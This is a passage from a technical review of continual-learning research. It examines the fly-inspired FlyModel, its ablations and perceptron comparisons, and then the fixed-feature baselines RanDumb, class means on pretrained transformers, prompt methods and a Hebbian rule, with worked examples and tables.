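The FlyModel takes a list x of d input features and expands it to about 40 times as many hidden units:

ψ = Θx.

Θ is a fixed random matrix of zeros and ones, in which each hidden unit adds up roughly a tenth of the inputs. The model then keeps the l largest positive values and silences the rest:

φᵢ = ψᵢ if ψᵢ is among the l largest, otherwise 0.

A rescaling puts every φᵢ between 0 and 1. Each class has one output unit, and the model picks the class with the highest score, Σᵢ wᵢⱼφᵢ. The only weights that learn are the wᵢⱼ between hidden unit i and class j:

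wᵢⱼ ← (1 − α)wᵢⱼ + βφᵢ if j is the correct class
wᵢⱼ ← (1 − α)wᵢⱼ otherwise.

Here β is the learning rate and α is a slow background decay, which is set to zero in the experiments. With α at zero, an example changes only the weights from active units to the correct class. Shen and colleagues call this partial freezing. They also cap every weight at 1, since real synapses cannot grow without limit.

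A toy version has four inputs and six hidden units, one for each pair of inputs, and keeps two units active. It learns from three images.

| Image | Class | Inputs | Hidden sums, units 1 to 6 | Active units after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 4, 3, 5, 1, 3, 2 | Unit 1 (0.8), unit 3 (1) |
| Second | B | 0, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5 | Unit 4 (0.8), unit 6 (1) |
| Third | B | 2, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 5, 1, 3, 4 | Unit 3 (1), unit 6 (0.8) |

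All weights start at zero and β is 0.1. The first image raises class A's weights from units 1 and 3 to 0.08 and 0.10. The second raises class B's weights from units 4 and 6 to 0.08 and 0.10. The third image belongs to class B but shares unit 3 with the first, and the model initially misclassifies it, scoring 0.10 for A and 0.08 for B. The update raises B's weights from units 3 and 6 to 0.10 and 0.18 and leaves A's weights unchanged, so B's score for this image becomes 0.244. If the first image returns, A scores 0.164 and B scores 0.10, so the model still classifies it correctly.

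The model strengthens connections to the correct output, whereas the real fly weakens connections to the opposite one. Shen and colleagues point out that the two rules are equivalent when there are only two behaviours. With more classes, the fly's rule would have to weaken connections to every incorrect output, which they expect to cause more interference. The model also leaves out feedback connections and assumes that every Kenyon cell connects to every output neuron, when in the fly fewer than half typically do.

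### What the baselines shared with it

The experiments used the class-incremental setting and a single pass through the data. MNIST-20 combines the ten handwritten digits with ten kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, split into ten tasks of two classes each. CIFAR-100 was split into 25 tasks of four classes each. All the methods took features from a pretrained network as input instead of raw pixels. For MNIST-20, Shen and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten Japanese characters and used its last hidden layer. For CIFAR-100, they used features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

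Three baselines had some protection against forgetting: EWC, gradient episodic memory (GEM) and brain-inspired replay. GEM stores some old examples and uses them to check whether an update would raise the loss on earlier tasks. Brain-inspired replay stores no data because it trains a generative model that reproduces internal activity patterns from earlier tasks. A plain network had no protection. An "offline" network, retrained from scratch on all the classes so far in shuffled order, showed how well a network could do if it didn't have to learn the classes in sequence.

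All of these except brain-inspired replay, which kept its original design, had the same number of layers and units as the FlyModel.

| | MNIST-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | 84 | 512 |
| Hidden units | 3,200 | 20,000 |
| Hidden units active in the FlyModel | 160 (5%) | 200 (1%) |
| Weights the FlyModel can change | 64,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Weights the FlyModel changes per image, at most | 160 | 200 |
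| Weights the plain network can change | 332,800 | 12,240,000 |

Shen and colleagues concluded that the methods differed mainly in how they store and preserve memories. But the architectures were not fully matched. The baselines had all-to-all connections, ordinary rectifier units with no limit on how many could be active, and a first layer that backpropagation kept changing. The FlyModel had sparse connections, a fixed first layer, and sparse activity, which alone can reduce forgetting.

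Shen and colleagues also set l, the number of active units, to the number of hidden units divided by the total number of classes, which was 20 or 100. This total included classes that had not yet arrived, so a continual learner would not normally know it.

Each method's settings came from a grid search on each dataset, which made the tuning more even-handed than in many comparisons. The learning rate was 0.001 on both datasets for GEM, brain-inspired replay and the plain network. For EWC it was 0.1 on MNIST-20 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100, with a penalty strength of 1,000 on both. For the FlyModel it was 0.01 on MNIST-20 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. Brain-inspired replay otherwise kept its original defaults, so it may have had less tuning than the other methods. The preprint lists the selected values but not the ranges searched. The search also maximised accuracy on the same benchmarks that appear in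 the results, a practice that Cha and Cho criticised.

### Accuracy and memory loss

The table gives accuracy on MNIST-20 after five tasks, when the models had seen all ten digits, with the standard deviation over five runs. Memory loss is the forgetting measure defined earlier, averaged over the tasks once the models had trained on all ten.

| Method | Accuracy after five tasks (%) | Average memory loss (points) |
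|---|---|---|
| FlyModel | 86 ± 0.06 | 7 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 77 ± 2 | 42 |
| GEM | 69 ± 2 | 24 |
| EWC | 58 ± 10 | 27 |
| Plain network | 19 ± 0.03 | Nearly 100 for all but the last task |

After all ten tasks, the FlyModel had an accuracy of 75%, at least 19 percentage points above every other continual learner and 11 below the offline network. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 41%, at least 15 points above the other continual learners and 13 below the offline network.

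These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs, and the baselines were not weak. EWC's 58% is surprisingly good for a class-incremental test, since van de Ven and colleagues found that EWC did barely better than no protection against forgetting when networks learned digits from pixels. The ready-made features, the very wide hidden layer and the single pass through the data may all have helped EWC here. However, the comparison left out plain replay of stored images.

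The baselines may have been trained on both classes of each pair mixed together, which would have made learning easier. The preprint describes the images of each class arriving in a block, even within a task. A plain network trained that way should have forgotten the first class of a pair by the time it finished the second. Yet its memory loss was close to 100 points, which is possible only if it could classify both classes accurately when the task ended.

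The FlyModel's own results cannot depend on the order at all. With α at zero, the weights of class j are simply

wⱼ = β Σ φ, summed over the training images of class j,

with any weight that would exceed 1 held at 1. A sum is the same in any order, and because every change is positive, the cap does not alter this. Shuffled training would produce exactly the same weights. The 11-point gap to the offline network is therefore not forgetting. It is the cost of using a fixed expansion and a simple rule.

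The same reasoning explains the 7 points of memory loss. Later tasks never overwrite the weights of an earlier class, but they add classes that can outscore it. Cumulative forgetting, which excludes the outputs for later classes, would be exactly zero.

Low forgetting did not guarantee good accuracy in these experiments either. On CIFAR-100, GEM had slightly negative memory losses, meaning that later learning improved its accuracy on earlier tasks, but its final accuracy was still at least 15 points below the FlyModel's.

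### How much came from the sparse code

Shen and colleagues replaced each of the model's two parts to test them separately. They replaced the sparse code with a dense one, which used the same random expansion but skipped the step that silences most units. They replaced the fly rule with gradient descent, training the output layer as a logistic regression, a standard one-layer classifier. The table gives final accuracies in per cent.

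| Version | MNIST-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code, fly rule | 75 | 41 |
| Sparse code, logistic regression | 54 | 21 |
| Dense code, average over both rules | 7 | Below both sparse versions |

On MNIST-20, making the code sparse raises logistic regression's accuracy from about 7% to 54%, and switching to the fly rule adds another 21 points. The sparse code accounts for about 69% of the total gain if it is introduced first, and nearly all of it if it is introduced second, because the fly rule barely improves accuracy with a dense code.

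The rule's relative contribution was larger on CIFAR-100. Adding the rule to the sparse code raised accuracy by 20 points, while adding the sparse code to logistic regression could have raised it by at most 21, since accuracy cannot start below zero. The two contributions are therefore close to equal when the rule is added second.

The sparse code with logistic regression reached 54% on MNIST-20 without replay or a penalty on changing weights, while the best protected baseline reached at most 56%. A gradient-trained output layer could therefore also use much of what set the FlyModel apart from its baselines.

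The dense code may have failed with the fly rule simply because the learning rate was too high. In a dense code, nearly every unit is active for every image. If the average activity is 0.3 and the learning rate β is 0.01, as in the sparse model, a typical weight reaches its cap after about 330 images. MNIST-20 has about 6,000 training images per class, so all 20 classes would end up with nearly the same weights, and accuracy would be near chance. A much lower rate would avoid this. Unless Shen and colleagues retuned the rate for the dense version, its low accuracy is weak evidence that the fly rule needs sparsity.

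The 21 points from the rule also depend on a learning rate, this time that of logistic regression. Its update for class j is

Δwⱼ = η(tⱼ − pⱼ)φ,

where tⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pⱼ is the predicted probability. When all weights are zero, every one of the k classes has probability 1/k. If η is so small that the probabilities hardly move during the single pass, the weights end at

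wⱼ = η(Σ φ over class j − (1/k) Σ φ over all classes).

The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class wins. The remaining term is the fly rule's sum, apart from the cap. Logistic regression with very small steps is therefore almost the same classifier as the FlyModel and keeps old classes just as well. With larger steps it does forget, because correcting errors then lowers the weights of earlier classes. The ablation shows that the fly rule beat logistic regression at the step size used, but not that gradient learning makes an output layer forget.

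### Four versions of the perceptron

To find out which part of the fly rule protects memories, Shen and colleagues compared it with the perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s. The perceptron changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. It then adds the input to the weights of the correct class and subtracts it from those of the class it chose. The fly rule learns from every example and never subtracts. Shen and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two differences on the same sparse code.

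| Rule | Adds to the correct class | Subtracts from the wrongly chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Classic perceptron | Only after a mistake | Yes |
| Perceptron without subtraction | Only after a mistake | No |
| Perceptron that always adds | After every example | Yes |
| Fly rule | After every example | No |

The fly rule did significantly better than the other three on both datasets. The rules that always add beat those that update only after a mistake. Dropping the subtraction improved results for the rules that always add, but made no major difference for those that update only after a mistake.

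In the toy example, subtraction would make the model forget the first image. When the third image arrives, the model wrongly chooses A, so a classic perceptron would raise B's weight from unit 3 and lower A's by 0.10, to zero. The first image would then score 0.064 for A and 0.10 for B, and the perceptron would wrongly choose B. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect with real digits. With subtraction, the model learned to tell classes apart faster at first, but it also forgot faster, especially when the digits were similar, such as 3 and 5.

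Learning only from mistakes causes another problem. Under that rule, a new class gains weight only until it outscores the existing classes. A class that arrives late may need larger weights because it has more classes to outscore. It can then win on images of older classes, which are no longer being trained. Always adding gives each class a total that depends on its own examples and not on when it arrived. This probably explains why dropping the subtraction was not enough.

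Shen and colleagues also constructed a case in which the perceptron forgets classes that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. Each class has a single example, a list of d zeros and ones in which exactly half the entries are ones. Any two examples share d/4 ones. With d = 4, three such examples are

x₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0), x₂ = (1, 1, 0, 0), x₃ = (1, 0, 0, 1).

The ideal weights for each class are a copy of its own example, because they give a score of 2 for the right class and 1 for the others. The perceptron first sets w₁ to x₁, as it should. When x₂ arrives, the perceptron misclassifies it as class 1, so it sets w₂ to x₂ and changes w₁ to x₁ − x₂. Now x₁ scores 1 for both classes. When x₃ arrives, the perceptron misclassifies it as class 2, so it sets w₃ to x₃ and changes w₂ to x₂ − x₃. At the end, only class 3 scores higher than the others on its own example. The fly rule would have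 kept all three copies and classified all three examples correctly.

Shen and colleagues call the damaged weights useless, which is slightly too strong. In their construction, each old class ends in an exact tie with the newest one, so a small correction would restore it. The perceptron is also guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes on separable data, whatever the order of the examples. But it may have to see earlier classes again to benefit from that guarantee, and in continual learning those classes do not reappear.

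### Why the weights become class means

When classes are the same size and no weight has reached its cap, the sum formula above makes each class's weights equal to its mean φ times a constant shared by all classes. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that the weights converge to scaled means. The FlyModel is in effect a class-mean classifier that compares an image with each mean by a dot product, so a class with far more examples than the others would have an unfair advantage.

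Class means do not always separate classes that a perceptron could learn to separate. Suppose class A has the single example (1, 0) and class B has the single example (3, 1), so each class's mean is its one example. A's example then scores 1 for A but 3 for B, so the classifier assigns it to B, and more training only multiplies both scores. A perceptron could find weights that separate the two classes if it saw both examples repeatedly.

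Shen and colleagues therefore require a stronger condition, which they call γ-separation. If μⱼ is the mean of class j, every example x of that class must satisfy

x · μⱼ ≥ γ + x · μⱼ′

for every other class j′, with γ above zero. When this holds, the class means classify everything correctly, and reasonably accurate estimates of them are enough.

Raw features may well fail this test, and here the sparse code helps. A second theorem assumes that the data consist of prototypes, any two of which have a cosine similarity of at most ξ. The expansion reduces the overlap between them to at most f(ξ), as a share of the active units. If no class has more than N₀ prototypes, the separation after coding is

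γ = 1/N₀ − f(ξ).

For a dense random expansion in which a fraction a of the units is active, f(ξ) is roughly a^(1 − ξ). With 5% active and ξ = 0.5, f(ξ) is about 0.22, and the guarantee covers classes with up to four prototypes. With 1% active, it covers classes with up to nine. Sparser codes can therefore handle more varied classes, but the theorem does not cover a class with dozens of prototypes at this level of similarity.

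The cap on the weights makes it harder to apply the proof to the experiments. At the settings used for MNIST-20, a unit's weight for a class reaches the cap of 1 once the unit has been fully active for 100 images of that class, which is fewer than 2% of them. After that, the weight is the same whether the unit responds to a twentieth of the class or to all of it. Shen and colleagues report that most weights did not reach the cap and that, in their own check, the weights approached the scaled means. But most units are silent for most classes, so the weights that reached the cap probably belonged to the units each class used most.

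### Two attempts to repeat the result

In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) found a similar ranking on a different dataset, CIFAR-10, with the classes learned two at a time. All methods received the same 256 features from a frozen, pretrained network. With 10,000 hidden units, the FlyModel reached 82%, compared with 67% for memory aware synapses (another penalty on changing important weights), 65% for EWC, 44% for synaptic intelligence and 21% for a plain network. A network trained on all the classes together reached 93%.

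Careful tuning made the penalty methods perform much better than earlier reports suggested. But they trained for 2,000 epochs on each pair of classes, a number chosen to encourage forgetting, while the FlyModel trained for one. Width also had a large effect. With the same learning rule but 1,000 hidden units instead of 10,000, the FlyModel's accuracy fell to 70%.

*Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2022), which proposes a different method for the same problem, reran the FlyModel for 2,000 epochs per pair. The model's accuracy rose at the start of each new pair but quickly fell, and by the end it could not learn new classes. The researchers interpreted this as strong catastrophic forgetting.

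The cap offers a more specific explanation. The rerun used a learning rate of 0.005, so over 2,000 epochs even a unit that responds to a single image at a tenth of full activity adds 2,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 1 to its weight, enough to reach the cap. Almost every connection that a class uses would end at full strength, and the class's weights would no longer distinguish common features from rare ones. If the rerun kept the cap, the old classes had become too broad rather than being overwritten, and a new class could at best tie with them. Dividing the learning rate by 2,000 would give exactly the same weights as a single pass at the original rate, but this requires knowing in advance how many times the data will repeat.

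### What kind of learning the experiments compared

The FlyModel trains only its output layer. The first layer stays fixed in all four versions of the ablation, so none of them requires assigning errors to hidden units. Logistic regression also calculates its error at the output and applies it there. The ablation therefore compares two output rules and provides no evidence about credit assignment in deep networks. For a single layer, even the gradient rule is not especially implausible biologically, since it multiplies the sending unit's activity by an error available at the receiving unit.

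The main baselines did send errors back to a hidden layer, but this may have hurt them more than it helped. The input features were already good, so there was less to gain from training that layer, and every change to it could disturb what the output layer had learned. The experiment cannot show whether the baselines forgot because backpropagation assigned credit badly or because their hidden layer was trainable and densely active, while the FlyModel's was fixed and sparse.

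Shen and colleagues deliberately set feature learning aside to "disentangle representation learning from associative learning" and study only the second. In the 2023 paper, they describe the scope of the result more carefully than in the preprint, presenting it as an advantage over other brain-inspired methods with similarly simple architectures. They still list the absence of backpropagation among the model's strengths. The two layers they modelled do not use backpropagation, but the image networks that supplied the features were trained with it.

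They did not test a class-mean classifier directly on those 84 or 512 features, so we cannot tell how much the fly's expansion and sparse code added to features that may already have separated the classes well.

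## How much fixed input features explain

The fly experiments did not show how much their pretrained features contributed to the results. One way to find out is to compare a network that keeps learning with a method that uses fixed features and a classifier that only averages. If the fixed-feature method does as well, feature learning added nothing to the result on that test.

### RanDumb, step by step

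Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *RanDumb*, took this idea to an extreme. They started from raw pixels and fixed the features before any data arrived. Their method treats an image as a list x of numbers, 784 for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph. It draws D random vectors ω from a normal distribution, never changes them, and computes two features from each:

φ(x) = (1/√D) [cos(ω₁ᵀx), sin(ω₁ᵀx), …, cos(ω_Dᵀx), sin(ω_Dᵀx)].

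These random Fourier features change what counts as similar. Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y) is the average of cos(ωᵀ(x − y)) over the random vectors. If the entries of ω have variance 2γ, this average approaches

exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

as D grows. The value is close to 1 for two nearly identical images and close to 0 for two very different ones. A flat boundary between classes in the new features can therefore be a curved one among the pixels. The experiments used 25,000 features.

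The second step is decorrelation, which corrects for features that vary by different amounts or vary together. For each class c, with mean feature vector μ_c, the method computes the distance

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and picks the class with the smallest one. S is the covariance matrix of the features, and the small constant λ keeps its inverse stable.

An example with two features shows why this matters. Suppose class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 2), and the first feature has a variance of 100 while the second has a variance of 1. An image at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from A and 5 from B, so it is assigned to B if we use plain distances to the class means. Dividing each squared difference by its feature's variance gives 0.09 for A and 4.01 for B. The image clearly fits A better, because a difference of 3 in the first feature is small compared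 with that feature's standard deviation of 10.

RanDumb learns by updating the class means and S. Both come from sums over the images, so the order of the classes doesn't affect the final classifier, just as with the fly rule. RanDumb also stores no images, but it needs a lot of memory. A covariance matrix for 25,000 features has 625 million entries, about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the whole CIFAR-100 training set takes about 0.15 gigabytes.

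### Where random features beat learned ones

The test closest to RanDumb's design introduces one class at a time and allows a single pass through the data. The table shows final accuracies in per cent. MiniImageNet has 100 classes of photographs, which RanDumb used at 32 by 32 pixels.

| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | None | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
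| Plain replay | 500 | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| VAE-GC | None | 84.0 | 42.7 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| PEC | None | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | None | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| One network, all classes shuffled, one pass | All | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

VAE-GC and PEC each train a separate small network for every class, so later classes cannot overwrite earlier ones. RanDumb's lead over them must therefore come from better features or a better classifier, not from less forgetting.

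The last row shows how little a network can learn in one pass even when the data does not arrive in sequence. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is only 4.4 points higher than RanDumb's. Prabhu and colleagues call such benchmarks over-constrained and report that RanDumb covers 70 to 90% of the gap to joint training, but those percentages are RanDumb's accuracy divided by that of joint training. On CIFAR-10, a plain class-mean classifier on pixels scores 28.5%, and RanDumb covers 59% of the gap between that baseline and joint training. Their criticism still holds, because a test on which networks learn so little cannot show whether one learning rule builds better features than another.

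Networks allowed more passes over the data did not always beat RanDumb. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with unlimited training within each task and no stored images, the best of four network methods reached 24.6% accuracy, compared with RanDumb's 28.6%. In a task-incremental version with replay, RanDumb reached 74.8%, almost 30 points above a ResNet-18 but below the 76.8% of a very wide convolutional network.

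RanDumb lost to both PEC and GDumb on CIFAR-10, so its abstract overstates the results in describing it as better on all the standard online benchmarks. GDumb, which stores images and trains a new network on them at the end, reached 61.2% with 1,000 images. Most of the competitors' figures came from earlier papers rather than new runs, and some of the margins are small. Adding a mirrored copy of each image raised RanDumb's CIFAR-100 score by 1.7 points, most of its 2.1-point lead over PEC.

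The order of the data has no effect on RanDumb, so its 28.6% on CIFAR-100 can also be roughly compared with the replay results of Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues. It matches plain replay with 2,000 stored images but falls far short of the 43.0% that replay reached with 8,000. Learned features therefore do better than fixed ones once the network has enough old data to learn them from.

Prabhu and colleagues also removed the two steps separately.

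| Version | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features and decorrelation | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 |
| Decorrelation only | 88.0 | 41.6 | 19.0 |
| Random features only | 83.8 | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| Class means of raw pixels | 82.1 | 28.5 | 10.4 |

On their own, the random features add less than 2 points to pixel averages. They become valuable only with decorrelation, which adds 6 to 13 points even without them. This is relevant to the FlyModel, which has a random expansion and class means but no decorrelation step. (It does have a sparse code, which RanDumb lacks.)

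A classifier built from the average pixels of each digit scores 82.1% on class-incremental MNIST (bottom row), where EWC scores about 20%. A brain-inspired rule can therefore beat EWC by about 60 points on this test without learning any features.

Better random features make an even stronger baseline. Jučas and Pan (2026), in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*, passed images through random convolutions and random recurrent networks that scan the image in four directions, then used averaged classifiers of nearly the same kind as RanDumb's. On CIFAR-100 split into 10 tasks, with no stored images, this method was less accurate than EFC++, which keeps training its network and corrects its stored class statistics as the features drift. But EFC++'s accuracy fell from 52.7% with 10 tasks to 42.1% with 20, 27.0% with 50 and 16.4% with 100. The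 random features have the same final accuracy for any number of tasks, and they were ahead from 20 tasks on. Whether learned features beat fixed ones can therefore depend on the experimenter's arbitrary choice of how many tasks to split the dataset into.

### Class means on a pretrained transformer

Pretrained features make the trivial classifier much stronger. In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) froze a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and assigned each test image to the class whose mean feature vector was nearest.

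The paper's first version reported 88.53% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, a figure that is still quoted. A revised version in March 2023 corrected it to 83.70%. That is just below the 83.83% reported for L2P, a much more elaborate method using the same transformer, and about 7 points below joint training at 90.85%. Later results from other groups are closer to the corrected figure.

The corrected result is still impressive. EWC reached 47.0% from the same pretrained weights. Ordinary training of a new output layer on the frozen features reached only 17.7%, so a gradient-trained classifier forgot almost everything even when its input features could not change.

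That failure is easy to prevent. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, also trained an output layer on a frozen transformer, but they masked the outputs for all classes outside the current task, so training could not lower the scores of old classes. The layer reached 83.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.7% for class means in the same code. The two experiments differed in other details, but the mask has much the same effect as the fly rule's lack of a subtraction step, and it works with ordinary gradient descent.

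Thede and colleagues mainly studied a family of methods that includes L2P. These methods leave the transformer frozen and learn prompts, a few extra vectors that are fed into it alongside the image. L2P keeps a pool of prompts and selects some for each image by matching the image to learned keys. In theory, different tasks use different prompts, so learning one task doesn't overwrite what was learned for another.

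In practice, the selected prompts hardly varied between images. On a scale where 100 means every image received the same prompts, L2P scored 97 on CIFAR-100. Removing prompt selection raised L2P's accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%. Accuracy usually fell when a network already trained on all the classes selected the prompts, even though this should have helped. In one method, it fell from 86.2% to 79.8%.

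Thede and colleagues then built the simplest possible version, OnlyPrompt, which always uses the same prompt. With 770 trainable parameters outside the output layer, it averaged 69.4% over nine datasets. The best elaborate method averaged 69.3% with 384,000, and the others averaged between 64.6% and 67.1%. The number of parameters a method could change mattered most, because the network could not adapt with too few and forgot with too many. The developers of the elaborate methods had credited a mechanism for results that came from something simpler, and researchers could make the same mistake with brain-inspired models.

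Class means did not win everywhere, as some of the datasets show (accuracy in per cent).

| Dataset | Class means | Masked output layer | OnlyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
| CUB (bird species) | 85.1 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| OmniBench (varied objects) | 73.3 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 53.3 | 66.0 | 72.1 |
| DomainNet (photographs, sketches and other styles) | 45.2 | 63.7 | 66.4 |

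OnlyPrompt has a somewhat larger prompt here than in the nine-dataset average. On the bird images, the trained output layer distinguished species within a task well but was overconfident when similar species appeared in different tasks. Class means avoid this problem because they score every class the same way. On renditions and sketches, averaging in the original feature space wasn't good enough.

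Prabhu and colleagues tested pretrained features in a harder setting, where each task after the first two added only one class. With a transformer pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, class means scored 78.3% on CIFAR-100 and decorrelated class means 84.5%, while L2P scored 2.4%. They attribute L2P's low score to prompts that do not generalise. Masking could also explain it. If training masks the outputs of all other tasks and the current task has one class, that class is the only possible answer, so the loss is always zero and the network learns nothing.

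### What a brain-inspired classifier has to beat

A brain-inspired classifier that receives pretrained features should therefore at least beat class means on those same features, and preferably decorrelated class means too. Both baselines need only running sums, never overwrite an old class and have almost nothing to tune. If a model beats EWC or a fine-tuned network but not class means, its whole advantage may come from the features.

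That test is missing for the FlyModel, but a similar one exists for another brain-inspired model. Dynamic sparse distributed memory stores patterns at sparsely activated addresses and adds new addresses as data arrive. Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025), in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, compared it with class means on features from the same frozen ResNet-18. Class means did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. The memory may therefore help on harder problems, but far less than a comparison with networks that forget would suggest.

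Fly-CL, a newer version of the fly's design, has also done well. It applies the same kind of sparse expansion to features from a frozen transformer and fits a ridge classifier, which corrects for correlated features much as RanDumb does. *BISECT* (Saliencro, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares Fly-CL with its own method, which makes small updates to the transformer. Fly-CL did better on CIFAR-100 and CUB, while updating the transformer did better on ImageNet-R and DomainNet. Saliencro and colleagues attribute the first two results to the frozen features, which already separate the classes in those datasets. Thede and colleagues found the same division with plain class means, except on CIFAR-100, where the gaps are smaller. The dataset seems to predict which method does better more reliably than whether a method has a brain-inspired part.

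### A Hebbian rule on fixed audiovisual features

Inoue and colleagues also used fixed features to compare learning rules in hidden layers. Their study, introduced earlier, compared Hebbian learning, backpropagation and dense difference target propagation (DDTP), a version of target propagation. Every rule trained the same layers and widths on the same frozen features, with matched sparsity except in one dense baseline. The study did not test continual learning.

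The Hebbian rule extends Oja's rule to a whole layer. For the weight from input i to hidden unit j, with activities xᵢ and zⱼ,

Δwᵢⱼ = η zⱼ (xᵢ − Σₖ zₖwᵢₖ).

The sum is the hidden layer's combined prediction of input i, so units compete to represent the part that remains unexplained. After each step, negative weights are set to zero. The rule uses no labels and no error from the output. It is not strictly local, because the sum runs over every hidden unit, and Inoue and colleagues accept that a single cortical neuron may not have access to that sum.

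Their main measure was representational cost. After training, they removed each network's output layer and froze the rest. On top they put a noisy bottleneck Z of 256 numbers and a linear classifier, and trained both by gradient descent, with a penalty on how much Z retained about the last hidden layer's activity H. The task-information cost (CTI) is

CTI = I(Z; H) / I(Z; Y),

where Y is the class label and I is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. If Z carries 4 bits about the class and 84 bits about the hidden activity, the cost is 21. A lower cost means a more compact code. The idea is that maintaining extra activity patterns costs a brain energy, but CTI does not measure energy, and Inoue and colleagues present it only as a proxy.

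Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then CTI, at the bottleneck strength used in the paper's main comparison. AVE has 28 classes of video clips, Kinetics-Sounds has 30 and VGGSound100 has 100. "Shallow" means one hidden layer and "deep" means five.

| Dataset and depth | Hebbian | Sparse DDTP | Sparse backpropagation | Sparse backpropagation, no negative weights | Dense backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
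| AVE, shallow | 58.7 / 21 | 66.5 / 210 | 65.7 / 214 | 58.9 / 22 | 64.1 / 232 |
| AVE, deep | 58.9 / 22 | 52.9 / 161 | 54.2 / 344 | 8.0 / undefined | 62.5 / 344 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, shallow | 61.2 / 12 | 68.9 / 172 | 54.3 / 19 | 56.6 / 18 | 63.9 / 30 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, deep | 60.1 / 23 | 63.8 / 89 | 62.0 / 202 | 5.0 / undefined | 61.5 / 215 |
| VGGSound100, shallow | 60.7 / 21 | 62.7 / 100 | 62.8 / 25 | 56.0 / 18 | 62.8 / 26 |
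| VGGSound100, deep | 56.9 / 21 | 57.2 / 101 | 59.1 / 189 | 2.0 / undefined | 62.7 / 237 |

The Hebbian network is not the most accurate in any row of the table, but it uses fewer resources on average. By geometric mean, sparse backpropagation used 5.4 times as many resources as the Hebbian network and DDTP used 6.7 times as many, and both differences were statistically significant. The ratio varied widely. On shallow VGGSound100, backpropagation used only 1.2 times as many resources and was 2 points more accurate.

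The learning rule may not fully explain the low cost. In shallow networks, backpropagation without negative weights had about the same cost as the Hebbian network (22, 18 and 18 against 21, 12 and 21). It also used the Hebbian network's input scaling and normalisation, which standard backpropagation and DDTP did not. The ban on negative weights and the scaling together could explain much of the reduction, especially on AVE, where backpropagation's cost was 214 without them and 22 with them.

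The stronger evidence for the Hebbian rule comes from deep networks, where backpropagation failed under the same constraint. With skip connections and other help, backpropagation reduced its cost to 21 on VGGSound100, but its accuracy was 44.5%, against 56.9% for the Hebbian network. The backpropagation result comes from a single run. The Hebbian network's accuracy also fell to between 7 and 10% with ten hidden layers.

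On the raw pixels of handwritten digits, backpropagation was the more accurate rule and also had the lower cost, 9.3 against 12.1. The low cost of Hebbian learning may therefore depend on features that large networks had already organised. Inoue and colleagues took their features and data splits from work on class-incremental audiovisual learning, so a sequential version of the experiment should be practical. It would show whether compact codes also overlap less between tasks, as they would need to in order to reduce forgetting.

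### What fixed features leave out

The objection to all these tests is that freezing the features removes the hardest part of the problem. In the real world, a continual learner has to build features for unfamiliar inputs without damaging the features it already has. A network with frozen features doesn't have to do this, so its performance on later tasks depends on how well its existing features suit them.

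Bayle and colleagues make the strongest version of this argument. A pretrained network keeps the details that mattered for its training task and discards others, which no later classifier, brain-inspired or otherwise, can recover. Choosing a pretrained network therefore amounts to a guess about future data. They constructed synthetic images very different from the pretraining photographs and found that the extracted features no longer distinguished the classes.

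The problem is milder with natural images. Using the ImageNet-21k transformer, Prabhu and colleagues found that decorrelated class means came within 7 points of joint training on CIFAR-100. The same method fell 20 points short on a dataset of car models and almost 29 short on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. A method that safely improves its features could therefore show a much larger gain on those two datasets than on CIFAR-100.

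*LibContinual* (2025), a software library and survey, suggests instead that for many continual learning problems the central difficulty is using and combining the rich features a pretrained model already has, rather than learning new ones. The results above support this for photographs of everyday objects, but much less for sketches or unusual images, and not at all for the synthetic data. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) more broadly questions whether solutions built for a growing list of classes carry over to other kinds of continual learning.

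### Which problems remain for large pretrained models

Forgetting may matter less than the field has assumed. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) argues that the field concentrated on small networks and on the wrong problems. Large language models go through several training stages with very different data, from general text to reinforcement learning. Lampinen reasons that this procedure could not work if each stage badly damaged what the model had learned in earlier ones.

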